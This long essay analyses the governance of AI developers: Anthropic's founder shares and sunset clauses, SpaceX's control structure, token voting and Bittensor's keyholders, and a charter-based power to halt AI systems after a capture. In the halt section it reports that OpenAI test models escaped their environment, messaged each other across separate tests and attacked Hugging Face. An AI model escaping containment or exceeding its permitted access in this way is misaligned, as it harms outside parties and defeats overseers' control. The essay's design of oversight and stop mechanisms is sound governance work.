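Class F has no fixed number of votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, describes how the charter resets the share's weight for each vote so that it always carries 50.1 per cent of the total. The founders' ordinary shares add to this. Financial Express puts each founder's holding after the listing at 3.2 per cent of the Class A stock and 1.6 per cent of the total vote, so the seven together have about 22 per cent of the Class A stock and, with Class F, 61 per cent of the vote. Conventional founders' shares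 would give them the same 61 per cent with about 5.5 votes per share.

The two arrangements give the founders different voting power once they sell shares or give them away. All seven have pledged 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity to charity. The table compares their combined votes under Class F with the votes they would have if they held 5.5-vote shares that became ordinary shares when transferred. It assumes that all seven remain members of Founder LLC.

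| Founders' part of Class A stock | Votes with Class F | Votes with 5.5-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 22.4%, as at the listing | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| 11.2%, after parting with half | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| 4.5%, after parting with 80 per cent | 52.3% | 20.5% |

Even the small decline under Class F may not happen if a founder keeps the votes on donated shares. Dario Amodei already has the irrevocable right to vote about 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds, roughly 2 per cent of the total the prospectus attributes to him.

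### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share has no end date. Libnanews reports that the process of ending it begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic buys back the share for nothing 450 days later, almost eighteen months after the number of eligible founders fell below three. The share can also end in other ways, for example if Founder LLC dissolves.

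A founder loses membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times on a draft of the prospectus. The ownership requirement applies to each founder, which prevents the seven from selling all their shares and keeping their majority. According to the same report, the share ends when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remain. If successors count towards the minimum of three, the founders' company could keep replacing its members and the share might never end. Anyone copying this structure should leave successors out or let somebody other than the founders choose them.

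This arrangement expires when an event occurs, and until then the founders' combined power hardly declines. Each remaining founder's power grows as others leave, because directing the share takes four of seven members, three of five, or two of three. If the last three included both Amodeis, who are brother and sister, the two could decide every general shareholder vote at one of the world's most valuable companies. A clause meant to spread power over time should not concentrate it this way, even though the siblings might disagree, in which case the result would depend on the third founder or on the public.

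The wait could also be long. If each founder had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, and departures were independent, it would take about 21 years on average for five of the seven to leave. At 10 per cent a year, it would take a little over ten years. Departures could come much faster if the founders quarrelled or several retired once they were free to sell their shares. None has left in the more than five years since they started the company.

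Once Class F is gone, Class A holders decide the matters it used to control, and the trust keeps its right to elect most of the board. The directors' terms then become staggered, which KSL connects with Anthropic's concern about AI falling into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands. Staggered terms help protect the company from a hostile takeover once the founders can no longer vote one down.

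### Anthropic's reasons, and an alternative

Anthropic cites its mission to justify founder control. The prospectus calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. The company had already limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and chosen not to build image and video generators to keep its computing power for research and safety. Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that the founders' stake alone would give them only a limited say among public shareholders.

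Those decisions are some evidence that the founders will give up revenue. But Anthropic made them before Class F existed, when it had no public shareholders, so they don't show that the founders needed a majority of the votes. The trust's majority on the board already protects such decisions from ordinary investors. Class F adds protection against a buyer or an activist who wants the other three seats, and it protects the founders' influence as well as the mission. UA.News reports the company's warning that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, and says the structure has no direct precedent among public companies.

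There is a reasonable case for putting this power in a group. Seven people who have worked together for years can restrain a chief executive in private, and any four of them can outvote him. But all seven worked at OpenAI and left to start the same company, and people with that much shared history may defend one another when an outsider would not. Their agreement on safety makes the group dependable as long as their shared view is right, but it also makes each of them less likely to notice a mistake in that view.

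Anthropic could have made its founders' voting power decline gradually while keeping the advantages of Class F. A charter that can reset the shares' weight to 50.1 per cent at every vote can also reset it to 40 per cent after three years and 25 per cent after six. The founders would not lose votes by giving shares to charity, and new funding rounds would not speed up the decline. Outside investors would gain influence at each step, so the trust would need to be working before the founders' majority ended.

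### SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. According to Mukunda, Musk owned about 42 per cent of SpaceX when it listed on the stock market in 2026 and had 85 per cent of the votes. He is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer, he appoints most of the directors, and he cannot be fired. Whitehead explains that Musk and other insiders have shares with ten votes each. If only Musk had such shares, the formula would give him 88 per cent of the votes. The reported 85 per cent would follow if other insiders' ten-vote shares made up about 2 per cent of the company.

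With ten votes a share, Musk keeps a majority of the votes until his stake falls to one eleventh of the company, or about 9 per cent. He could therefore sell more than three-quarters of his holding and still outvote everyone else, assuming that the shares he sells become ordinary ones. Each sale reduces his votes, so in this one respect his power declines more steadily than that of Anthropic's founders, but he starts so far above a majority that the sales make little difference to his control for a long time.

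A more important difference is who can act against the chief executive. At Anthropic, four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei even if all seven founders objected. Musk faces no comparable body, and SpaceX, as a controlled company, also uses an exemption from the rule that most directors be independent. If Musk's judgment failed or he used xAI's models for his own ends, people inside the company could resign or protest but could not outvote him.

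SpaceX also shows that a founder can change which state's law governs his company. Musk moved it from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware court struck down his pay at the carmaker Tesla, a decision that was later overturned. Mukunda says Texas changed its laws to favour management and attract such companies. A sunset clause that depends on one state's courts should therefore require the guardians' consent before the company moves to another state, and bind any new company that takes over the business.

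### Founders who can vote to keep their votes

Founders with a majority of the votes can help pass a charter amendment that postpones the sunset clause meant to reduce their power. In Delaware, the board must normally propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, so a board mostly elected by guardians can refuse to propose one. Founders who control both the board and the stockholder vote can remove the clause whenever they want.

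The vote by unaffiliated shareholders that Bebchuk and Kastiel propose would fix most of this. Founders who hold 22 of 100 shares, with five votes on each, have 58.5 per cent of the votes and could approve an extension by themselves in an ordinary vote. If the charter excludes their shares, they need the support of more than 39 of the other 78. Relatives, employees or a friendly fund may hold some of those 78, so the charter should also exclude shares that the founders can vote by proxy.

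Investors might still give a founder another ten years because they expect her to release products sooner than the guardians would like. An AI developer should therefore require the guardians to consent as well, and limit each extension to perhaps two or three years. Anthropic's rules instead make it hard to end the founders' power early, because the founders can block stockholder approval of any amendment that would shorten Class F. If the trust decided in 2030 that Class F had lasted too long, its directors could propose an amendment, but the founders could vote it down.

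### A clock too slow for AI

A ten-year clause that began with Anthropic's listing would take effect in 2036. Ten years may suit a company whose products change slowly, but the founders of an AI developer could make their most consequential decisions in the first two or three. By 2036, they might already have released the model or signed the government contract that the clause's designer was worried about.

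A clause can instead tie the decline to the company's growth. Suppose a founder's votes fell when annual revenue reached $5 billion and again at $20 billion. According to The Legal 500, Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion between January and June 2026. It took in about $17 billion more in the third quarter. It would have passed both levels within nine months, while a clause that first reduced the founder's votes after three years would not yet have had any effect.

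That speed is also a problem, because a wider body would have had only months to learn how to use power that the founders had held for five years. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a small laboratory with no customers could train a very capable model. A trigger based on what the model can do would track danger more closely, but somebody has to test the model, and the founders' own staff may be the only people with full access. The charter could assign the testing to an outside evaluator and set a fixed date as a fallback, so that the founders gain nothing by delaying the test.

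### Influence without votes, and the lack of a successor

Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, after the board had fired him, shows that a founder can hold power without special voting rights. He had no special shares, so a sunset clause would have had nothing to remove. Founders whose votes have expired may keep their employees' loyalty and their personal ties to suppliers, and may be the only people who know why the company built its systems as it did.

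A company can reduce this dependence while the founders still have power. At least two other executives should know each major supplier and be able to take over negotiations. No founder should be the only person with the passwords needed to run the main systems. The founder could also take a month away every year while a deputy makes real decisions, including whether to release a model. The board would learn whether the company can run without her, and the staff would get used to taking orders from someone else. Founders may dislike the exercise for those reasons, so it should be part of the original agreement.

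Otherwise, the sunset may come when nobody competent is ready to take over. An event clause can cause this suddenly, because a founder's death ends her votes and her work on the same day. Anthropic's 450 days would give the board time to find new leaders, but they could also leave one or two people directing a majority of the votes for more than a year. A shorter period would be safer if the guardians cast those votes in the meantime and could keep the company running and fill empty seats, but not sell it or rewrite its purpose. Six months might be enough for a board that already has a named successor. A board that starts looking only after the founder has gone could easily need a year, and the people most likely to take charge in the meantime are the founder's closest allies or the largest investor.

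## Passing control to a wider body in stages

When a founder's special votes expire, other people's votes count for more. In an ordinary company those people are mostly large investors, so a designer who wants neither founders nor investors in charge has to prepare another body to take over. Progressive decentralisation, which hands over control in stages, comes from blockchain projects, whose founders had practical and legal reasons to promise to give it up.

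### Walden's playbook

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Developers can put programs on it that make trades or loans automatically. To decide on changes to these programs, many projects issue tokens, which are tradable and carry votes. Walden (2020), in *Progressive Decentralization*, advised the founders of such projects to begin with full control and give it up gradually. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the paper, invests in such projects.

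At first, a small team makes every decision while it looks for a product that people want. It keeps the technical power to change the program or shut it down, because a committee would be too slow, and is open about this. Once the product has users, the team starts to involve them: it works in public, pays outside developers, seeks rough agreement on decisions and limits what it can do alone. The lending service Compound, for example, delayed its upgrades by 48 hours so that users who disliked a change could leave before it took effect. In the last stage, the team distributes tokens to users and contributors and gives up its majority.

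Walden warned against changing the order. Tokens issued before there is a working product attract speculators, who have little reason to stay. A team that skips the middle stage may end up with "decentralization theater", in which few people vote and everyone still depends on the founders. In that case, he thought it more honest to acknowledge who is in control.

Walden also had a legal reason for the last stage. One test of whether American securities law applies to a token is whether buyers expect to profit from somebody else's efforts. He hoped that a token would stop being a security once the founders no longer mattered to its value. But a project could pass that test and still be easy to capture, for example if three people with no ties to the founding team held most of the votes. He conceded that no application had yet gone through all the stages in order.

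a16z crypto's *Progressive decentralization*, a later framework from the same firm, extends the idea to traditional organisations. One of Walden's safeguards loses much of its force at an AI developer. Compound's delay protects users because they can withdraw their money, but people harmed by a model they never used have nothing to withdraw.

### Who could receive control

The table lists seven bodies that could take over some of the founders' power. The last column gives the matters that each body's members would usually have the relevant knowledge or a legitimate claim to decide.

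| Body | How to assign votes | How to keep out fake identities | Decisions it could take well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token holders | One per token | Unnecessary, since splitting tokens between wallets gains no votes | Fees and spending from a common fund |
| Users | One per person | Identity documents, or a paid account several months old | Privacy, complaints and what products may refuse to do |
| Staff | One per employee | Payroll records | Electing some directors, raising safety concerns |
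| Member organisations, such as universities and charities | One each, perhaps in separate groups | Checks on who funds and controls each member | Appointing guardians, commissioning outside tests |
| Randomly chosen citizens | One each | A draw from a population register | Questions of value, after hearing evidence |
| Governments | One each, or weighted by population | Diplomatic recognition | Access to dangerous models, sharing benefits between countries |
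| Dispersed shareholders | One per share | A register of the real owners | Mergers, executive pay |

If votes are allocated in proportion to tokens or shares, nobody gains votes by creating fake identities, but anyone with enough money can buy control. A designer might cap each holder at 5 per cent of the votes. A holder with 30 per cent could then split the stake among six accounts, so the cap works only if somebody checks who owns them.

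Randomly chosen citizens are the hardest to bribe in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. If 30 per cent of the population supported someone trying to capture the developer, the chance that a random panel of 100 would contain a majority of supporters is less than one in 10,000. The captor would do better to influence the people who choose the panel's questions and brief its members. Citizens also need weeks to learn enough about a model to judge its release, whereas a standing body of member organisations could employ its own experts.

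Governments can bind companies that a users' vote cannot. But a council of many governments may be slow, and if the country that contributes the most funding has the most votes, it could gain control.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. The participants gave advice but gained no right to appoint a director or block a release.

### Open global investment

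The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model would spread control through share ownership. One or more AI companies, regulated by their home government, would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Rival countries and powerful investors would then have a stake in the companies' success, and so less reason to seize them or race against them. Bostrom considers this imperfect but more practical than a project run by one government or by an international organisation.

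Bostrom compares the alternatives using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a nationalised project and nobody else had any, about 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own it and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, so open investment would spread the gains a little more evenly.

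Nationalisation may, however, spread control more widely than a stock market listing. If all Americans had equal stakes, it would take about 170 million of them to form a majority, while a few dozen fund managers might cast most of a listed company's votes. But in practice a small number of officials would act for the American public, so a nationalised developer could also be captured.

Share classes can also separate ownership from control. Bostrom gives the example of shares with one, ten and 1,000 votes. If 1 per cent of shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1 per cent would carry 91 per cent of the votes. He would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely, but accepts that founders could receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. Anthropic's listing, for example, spread ownership among the public but left control with the trust and the founders.

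Critics object that the model would give enormous wealth to founders and early investors, whom they blame for making AI more dangerous. Some would accept it if the company first heavily diluted the existing owners' stakes. Bostrom answers that governments can tax very large gains, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. He acknowledges that people in poor countries would have little influence, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. That would help only if those institutions let the people they represent decide how to vote the shares.

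### Few voters and fewer deciders

Token voting is the best-measured example of handing control to a wide body, because blockchains record who holds the tokens and, often, how they vote. Turnout is usually low. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average of about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. *New Online Communities* (2023) cites a study of five organisations in which turnout was 1.77 per cent. At 6.3 per cent turnout, a faction that held 6 per cent of all votes and always took part would outvote everyone else.

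Voting rules cause some of the low turnout. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 token-governed organisations with large treasuries, 36 of which required holders to register their tokens before voting. Registration can keep an organisation's own tokens out of the count, but in 32 of the 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. Fifteen also made voters lock up their tokens for a period, which favours people with a long-term interest but prevents voters from selling during that time.

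A simple measure of concentration is the smallest number of parties who together hold more than half the votes. Researchers call it the Nakamoto coefficient, which *How Decentralized is the Governance of Blockchain-based Finance* (2021) traces to work by Srinivasan and Lee in 2017. Many token holders assign their votes to delegates, and *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that three delegates or fewer held a majority in half of the organisations it covered. The number was eight at Compound, according to *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022). Since many delegates don't vote, even fewer people make decisions. Pahari and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as three voters, on average, cast most of the votes on a Compound proposal.

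Delegation, which is meant to help busy token holders, can concentrate power further. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) compared what people wrote in the forums of 14 organisations with how delegates had behaved, and found that holders often chose delegates whose records did not match the holders' stated priorities. A popular website lets users rank delegates by voting power, so those who already have the most votes attract more. The evidence comes only from people who posted, most of them just once or twice.

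Project insiders hold much of the power in some organisations. *Slaying the Dragon* cites a study of 872 organisations, which found that insiders could, on average, decide votes alone in 7.54 per cent of them. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) describes what appears to be the same study and reports that insiders had decided at least one proposal by themselves in 20.4 per cent of the organisations.

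None of this proves that the large holders captured these projects. Someone with a third of the tokens loses a lot if the project fails, and may study each proposal more carefully than a thousand small holders would. At an AI developer, though, large holders would bear only a small part of the harm from a dangerous model, so the prospect of their own losses would restrain them less.

### Buying or borrowing a majority

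Low participation also makes a takeover cheaper. According to Pahari and colleagues' figures, Compound's holders had registered about 19.2 per cent of its tokens by September 2025. An outsider who bought slightly more than that from unregistered holders could have outvoted everyone already registered. At the market value of $186 million that Messias and Ide give for March 2026, the tokens would cost about $36 million, before the purchases drove up the price.

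Borrowing the tokens could be much cheaper than buying them. At 10 per cent annual interest, a three-day loan of $36 million in tokens would cost about $30,000. The borrower could vote and return the tokens without ever bearing the consequences of the decision. A loan that large might be unavailable, and lenders normally demand collateral, but the borrower would need that money only temporarily.

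Someone could also buy holders' votes. A holder with $2,000 in tokens would lose $200 if a bad proposal cut the tokens' value by a tenth, but she may still sell her vote for $20 because it will almost never change the result.

*Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* describes a study of about ten organisations in which some voters held tokens only for a single voting window. These voters may have borrowed the tokens, or they may have bought them to vote on one decision they cared about and then sold them. The finding does not show that short-term holders changed any result.

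An organisation can defend itself by counting only tokens that people held before a proposal became public, or by averaging each person's holdings over a month. It can also make voters lock up their tokens, though this reduces turnout somewhat. These rules stop people from voting with briefly borrowed tokens, but they don't stop a patient buyer or an investor who openly owns half of the votes.

### Who controls Bittensor

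Bittensor is probably the most prominent AI project that promises to follow this path. It pays people in its own token, TAO, to do AI work such as generating text or running models. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) put TAO's market value at $3.4 billion in March 2026 and counted 128 subnets, which are markets that each specialise in one task. Within a subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it.

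Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied the TAO that participants had staked, meaning pledged to the network in return for rewards and influence over scoring. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could form a majority. Stake was less concentrated in older and larger subnets, which is mildly encouraging for a plan that spreads power over time. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data end in February 2025, just before a major change to how Bittensor values subnets.

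Holding a majority of the stake in a subnet still doesn't let anyone rewrite the network's code. The December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance* promised to move the network from the Opentensor Foundation's control to community ownership. Three foundation employees, known as the Triumvirate, would make proposals, and a senate drawn from the largest validators would have to approve them. By mid-2026, according to a newer edition of *Governance*, the developers had removed the senate from the code, and there was no voting on the blockchain.

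Any two of the Triumvirate's three keyholders can change the code or pause the network, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*. The foundation has not disclosed who they are. Another organisation, the Rao Foundation, runs the computers that approve transactions. Token holders can influence which subnets receive new TAO, but they have no vote on the rules. Walden thought his playbook was less useful for projects that run their own blockchain, as Bittensor does, because he believed they had to be decentralised from the start.

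Central control has had one clear benefit in allowing a fast response to theft. On 2 July 2024 a thief began emptying Bittensor wallets with stolen keys. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that the Opentensor Foundation noticed unusual transfers after 20 minutes and stopped all transactions 15 minutes later. The thief took about $8 million, and waiting for a vote among thousands of holders would almost certainly have let the theft continue longer. But the same power let one organisation cut everyone off from their tokens for more than a day.

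In April 2026 Covenant AI, a large developer, left Bittensor in a dispute over who really controlled the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the three-key arrangement "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the Triumvirate in practice and had punished Covenant by suspending its subnets' rewards, restricting its control of its own discussion channels and selling tokens at damaging moments. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

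Steeves denied most of this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had no power to suspend rewards and no privileges beyond those of other TAO holders. He had sold some of his subnet tokens, which affects rewards as any sale does, but said they amounted to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three keys.

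Steeves had stepped down as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February, but Blockworks lists him as a core developer at the Rao Foundation, which develops the network's main code. That gives him influence, though it doesn't prove he directs the keyholders. While their names are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are independent of him. Even Bittensor Commons (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the network and named a director of the Opentensor Foundation in September, did not say who holds the keys.

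Steeves's June 2026 roadmap sets a target of full decentralisation by about December 2027. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, up to 20 selected people could propose changes. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. It would then go to at most 32 reviewers, half large stakeholders and half owners of successful subnets. The plan averages stakes over time and requires about 30 days of records before a stakeholder is eligible, which should prevent anyone from taking a seat just for a single vote.

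Reviewers would have one to two days to act, and a proposal would pass unless at least 51 per cent of them objected. With 32 reviewers, that means 17 objections, so if half of them missed the vote, the other 16 could not stop the proposal even if they all opposed it. Passing proposals by default helps the network make repairs quickly, but it counts absent reviewers as supporters. The Triumvirate could also block any proposal to replace its members, since nothing reaches the reviewers without its approval. Letting the reviewers replace a keyholder without the Triumvirate's consent would transfer much more power to them.

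### Obstacles at an AI developer

Anyone can read a blockchain program before voting to change it, but a large body can't safely inspect an AI developer's weights, because anyone with a copy could run or leak the model. Publishing the weights would let everyone inspect them, but the developer would lose control of the model. Some test results also have to stay secret, such as a method for making the model help with a cyberattack. A small panel could see the secret material and advise the other voters, but it would be an obvious target for capture and would need the same protections as guardians.

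Blockchains can also carry out a vote automatically, whereas an AI developer relies on executives and suppliers to do it, and the large computing clusters belong to companies that did not take part in the vote. If users voted to move a model from one cloud provider to another, the old provider could still demand payment under its contract and the new one could refuse the work. The founders should therefore get the main suppliers to recognise the new body's authority before they hand over any power.

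A wide body can also be too slow for urgent decisions. In 2024 Bittensor's foundation took 15 minutes to respond after it noticed the theft, while the planned system could take more than a week to approve a change. A wide body should not have to vote during an attack. It can decide in advance who may act in an emergency, for how long and on what grounds, and review their decisions afterwards.

Securities law makes tokens especially hard to use. Under the test Walden described, an AI developer's tokens would probably remain securities, because the company's value depends on its researchers and executives for as long as it has to compete. He noted that distributing securities to a large community is difficult and expensive for a startup. Votes that can't be sold and carry no claim on profit might avoid some of these rules, but a company would need current legal advice.

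If a nonprofit controls the developer, the same charity law that constrained OpenAI's restructuring could apply to each transfer of control, so it is easier to write the later stages into the charter at the start.

### Stage gates

A stage gate is a measurable condition that must be met before control passes to the next stage. The number of token holders is a poor gate because a million holders may leave every decision to three people. The Nakamoto coefficient is better, but only if it counts independent parties and the votes they actually cast.

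Suppose four parties hold 18, 14, 11 and 9 per cent of the votes, and six others hold 8 per cent each. The first four have 52 per cent, so the coefficient is four. If one firm manages the stakes of 11 and 9 per cent, the coefficient falls to three. If the six smaller holders also fail to vote, the firm and the holder of 18 per cent cast 38 of every 52 votes, and the coefficient falls to two. An auditor should therefore look for common ownership and coordinated voting. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) suggests asking whether large investors tell the founders how to vote, or the founders tell the investors.

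Very different structures can be compared by how many people must agree to a decision. Two keyholders can change Bittensor's code, and possibly only one decision-maker is needed if the same person directs them both. If the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors decide by simple majority, six of them can choose the company's board. Bittensor therefore needs the fewest people to agree, although it promises the most decentralisation and the two groups' powers are not identical.

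An AI developer could adopt gates like those below for a body whose members have unequal votes. The thresholds are suggestions. Even the lowest would be hard to meet, since only four of the organisations in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* had a coefficient of ten or more.

| Power that passes to the wider body | Fewest independent parties able to decide a vote | Turnout in each of the last three votes | Further condition |
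|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over changing the company's purpose | 10 | 20% of all votes | The body has its own lawyers and technical staff |
| Election of two of seven directors | 15 | 30% | The body has rejected a founders' proposal, and the company complied |
| Election of four of seven directors | 25 | 40% | The company has completed an emergency exercise without the founders |

If every user had an equal vote, the coefficient would look excellent even if one organisation controlled thousands of fake accounts. To detect this, an auditor could check a random sample of voters in person and look for groups that always vote together. For a citizens' panel, it would matter more whether members could choose their own experts and add questions to the agenda.

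Founders who want to stay in control could prevent a gate from being met, for example by holding votes at short notice or giving voters too little information. The charter should therefore set a deadline. If the wider body isn't ready by then, the founders' power should pass temporarily to the guardians, who would have to run the remaining votes and publish the auditor's results. The guardians might also want to keep the power, so the auditor should report to the wider body and the guardians' authority should end after a fixed period, perhaps two years.

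The gates should keep applying after the transfer. If one investor buys out several others and the coefficient drops from 25 to 4, the body could lose its power to elect a majority until it recovers. Returning that power to the founders would give them a reason to encourage such purchases, so the power should go to the guardians instead.

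## Building a power to halt the system

If someone captures a developer despite its special shares, sunset clauses and voting rules, the guardians need time to remove that person and a way to keep the models out of use in the meantime. A halt mechanism can provide both, but only if the keyholders know in advance what they may stop and when.

### What to stop

| What the order stops | What a captor can still do | Who bears most of the cost |
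|---|---|---|
| A new release | Use the unreleased model inside the company | The company, which loses expected sales |
| A training run | Use and sell every finished model | The company, which pays for idle computers |
| Customer access | Use every model inside the company | Customers and the company |
| All use of the weights | Very little with the company's own copies | Customers, the company and staff who work with the models |

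A power to halt the system has to cover use inside the company if it is meant to prevent capture. Blocking a release is easy, and it is enough when a board is rushing a product to market, but it does little against a chief executive who wants the model for himself. He could have it search staff messages for opponents, or lend it to a political ally, without releasing anything.

The order should suspend use of the weights without destroying them, so that a mistake loses only days of work. The charter can also require keyholders to choose the smallest stop that deals with the event. For example, they might suspend only the newest model and let customers keep using the older ones.

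### Which events permit a stop

A charter could simply allow a stop when "leadership is compromised". But an executive accused of this will deny it, and the engineers or cloud supplier who receive the order will have to guess whom to believe. The phrase is also loose enough for keyholders to use against an executive whose commercial plans they dislike. A better trigger is an event that an outsider can check from a document or a log without judging anyone's motives. Three drafts:

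- **Control.** One person, or several acting together, has gained the power to choose most of the directors or keyholders without the consent the charter requires. The share register, board minutes or a signed contract would prove it.
- **Obstruction.** For 72 hours after a written request, the company has withheld a record, a model or an interview that the charter entitles the guardians to have. The dated request and the company's reply, if any, would prove it.
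- **Bypass.** An executive has ordered staff to release, copy or run a model without the safety committee's required permission. The written order, an access log or matching statements from two employees would prove it.

The control trigger misses a founder who already has a lawful majority. The bypass trigger depends partly on employees being willing to talk, and a captor who replaces staff with AI leaves fewer witnesses, so someone outside the company should also receive the logs. The obstruction trigger is probably the most useful of the three, because anyone misusing a model has to hide the misuse from the people entitled to look for it. An honest mistake, such as losing a file, could also set it off, which is a reason to make the first halt short.

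The OpenAI directors' complaint in November 2023 about a pattern of misleading conversations would not have met any of these conditions. That seems right, because distrust of an executive is a good reason to investigate or dismiss him, but not to cut off every customer.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a power to halt the system needs separate triggers for accidents. Models OpenAI was training and testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that staff had noticed as early as May that agents from supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI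 patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

A rule that suspended any test after an unexplained connection to the internet would probably have stopped this one weeks earlier. It would also have interrupted harmless tests, but that is acceptable when an interruption delays work by hours and the people deciding case by case can misread the warning signs for two months.

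### Who confirms the event

If the keyholders can both declare that a trigger has occurred and act on it, they can stop the company whenever they like. The charter should give the power to declare a trigger to someone else, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser on call. The judge would have 24 hours to decide whether the evidence fits the trigger's wording, but would not decide whether a stop is wise.

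Twenty-four hours may be too long if a captor is copying the weights. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. Anyone who overrides a stop would have to give their name and a reason, and the supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act. The paper cites the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in recommending more records. Recording decisions not to act is still a good idea, because a keyholder can protect a captor by doing nothing.

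### How many keyholders must agree

Suppose there are seven keyholders. Each has a 20 per cent chance of being under the captor's control, in which case she refuses a justified stop. Each also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a stop when nothing has happened. For now, assume these chances are independent.

If four of the seven keyholders must agree to a stop, a captor can block it by controlling at least four. There are 35 ways to choose four people from seven, and each has a probability of 0.2⁴ × 0.8³, so the chance that exactly four are captured is 2.9 per cent. Adding the chances of five, six and seven brings the total to 3.3 per cent. If two keyholders are enough to order a stop, the captor must control at least six to block it. The same method gives the chance of a wrongful stop, using 5 per cent instead of 20.

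| Keyholders who must agree | Capture blocks a justified stop | Wrongful stop | Capture blocks a stop if all seven fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3.3% | 0.02% | 20% |
| Three | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Two | 0.04% | 4.4% | 20% |

In the last column, the keyholders' risks of capture are no longer independent. If one person appoints all seven, and there is a 20 per cent chance that this person is the captor or works for him, the quorum makes no difference. Even a small shared risk matters more than the choice of quorum. If there is a 5 per cent chance that all seven are captured together, and the original independent risks apply the rest of the time, capture blocks a stop 8.2 per cent of the time under the four-person rule and 5.0 per cent under the two-person rule. Different bodies should therefore appoint the keyholders, and the keyholders should live in more than one country so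 that no single government can give orders to all of them.

One convincing forgery could mislead all the keyholders, so wrongful stops have a shared risk too. The 4.4 per cent risk is for a single false alarm. Over ten independent false alarms, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 36 per cent if two keyholders can order a stop, and 0.2 per cent if four must agree.

The best quorum depends on what a wrongful stop costs. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $184 million a day, so losing three days' sales would cost around $550 million. Each false alarm would then cost an average of $25 million under the two-person rule, $2 million under the three-person rule and $100,000 under the four-person rule. If there were a hundred false alarms for every real capture, three would be the cheapest quorum as long as stopping a captor was worth between about $7 billion and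 $520 billion. These figures leave out customers who never come back, but they suggest three of seven is a sensible quorum for a short stop. A longer stop should require at least four.

### Carrying out and rehearsing a stop

An order to halt the system won't work if the only people who can carry it out work for the person it is aimed at. At least two teams with different managers should be able to carry it out, and the main cloud suppliers should agree by contract to follow an order signed by the keyholders without waiting for the chief executive. Employees who obey the order need protection from dismissal. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without punishment.

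Staff might refuse to halt the system, just as nearly all of OpenAI's staff refused to accept the board's dismissal of Altman. But guardians need only a few people to cooperate for an hour to carry out a halt, whereas installing a new chief executive requires hundreds to keep working for months. A halt is therefore one of the easier decisions for guardians to carry out against the staff's wishes, at least at first.

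Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and want tests under independent observation. Once a year, the company could shut down a minor service for an hour and time each step, from the first evidence of a problem to the shutdown of the last server. Someone should also phone the keyholders without warning on a Sunday. In the earlier example, if each keyholder also has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, the chance that a four-person stop fails triples to about 10 per cent. Each keyholder therefore needs a deputy.

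The exercise should include starting the service again, because executives who do not know whether they can restart safely will resist every stop.

### Who may restart

The first stop could end after 72 hours unless four of the seven keyholders extend it, and the extension could end after 30 days unless an arbitrator finds that the problem remains. These time limits avoid the need to let the chief executive restart the system, which would allow a captor to undo the stop with an order, or to require all seven keyholders to agree to a restart, which would allow one stubborn or corrupt keyholder to close the company.

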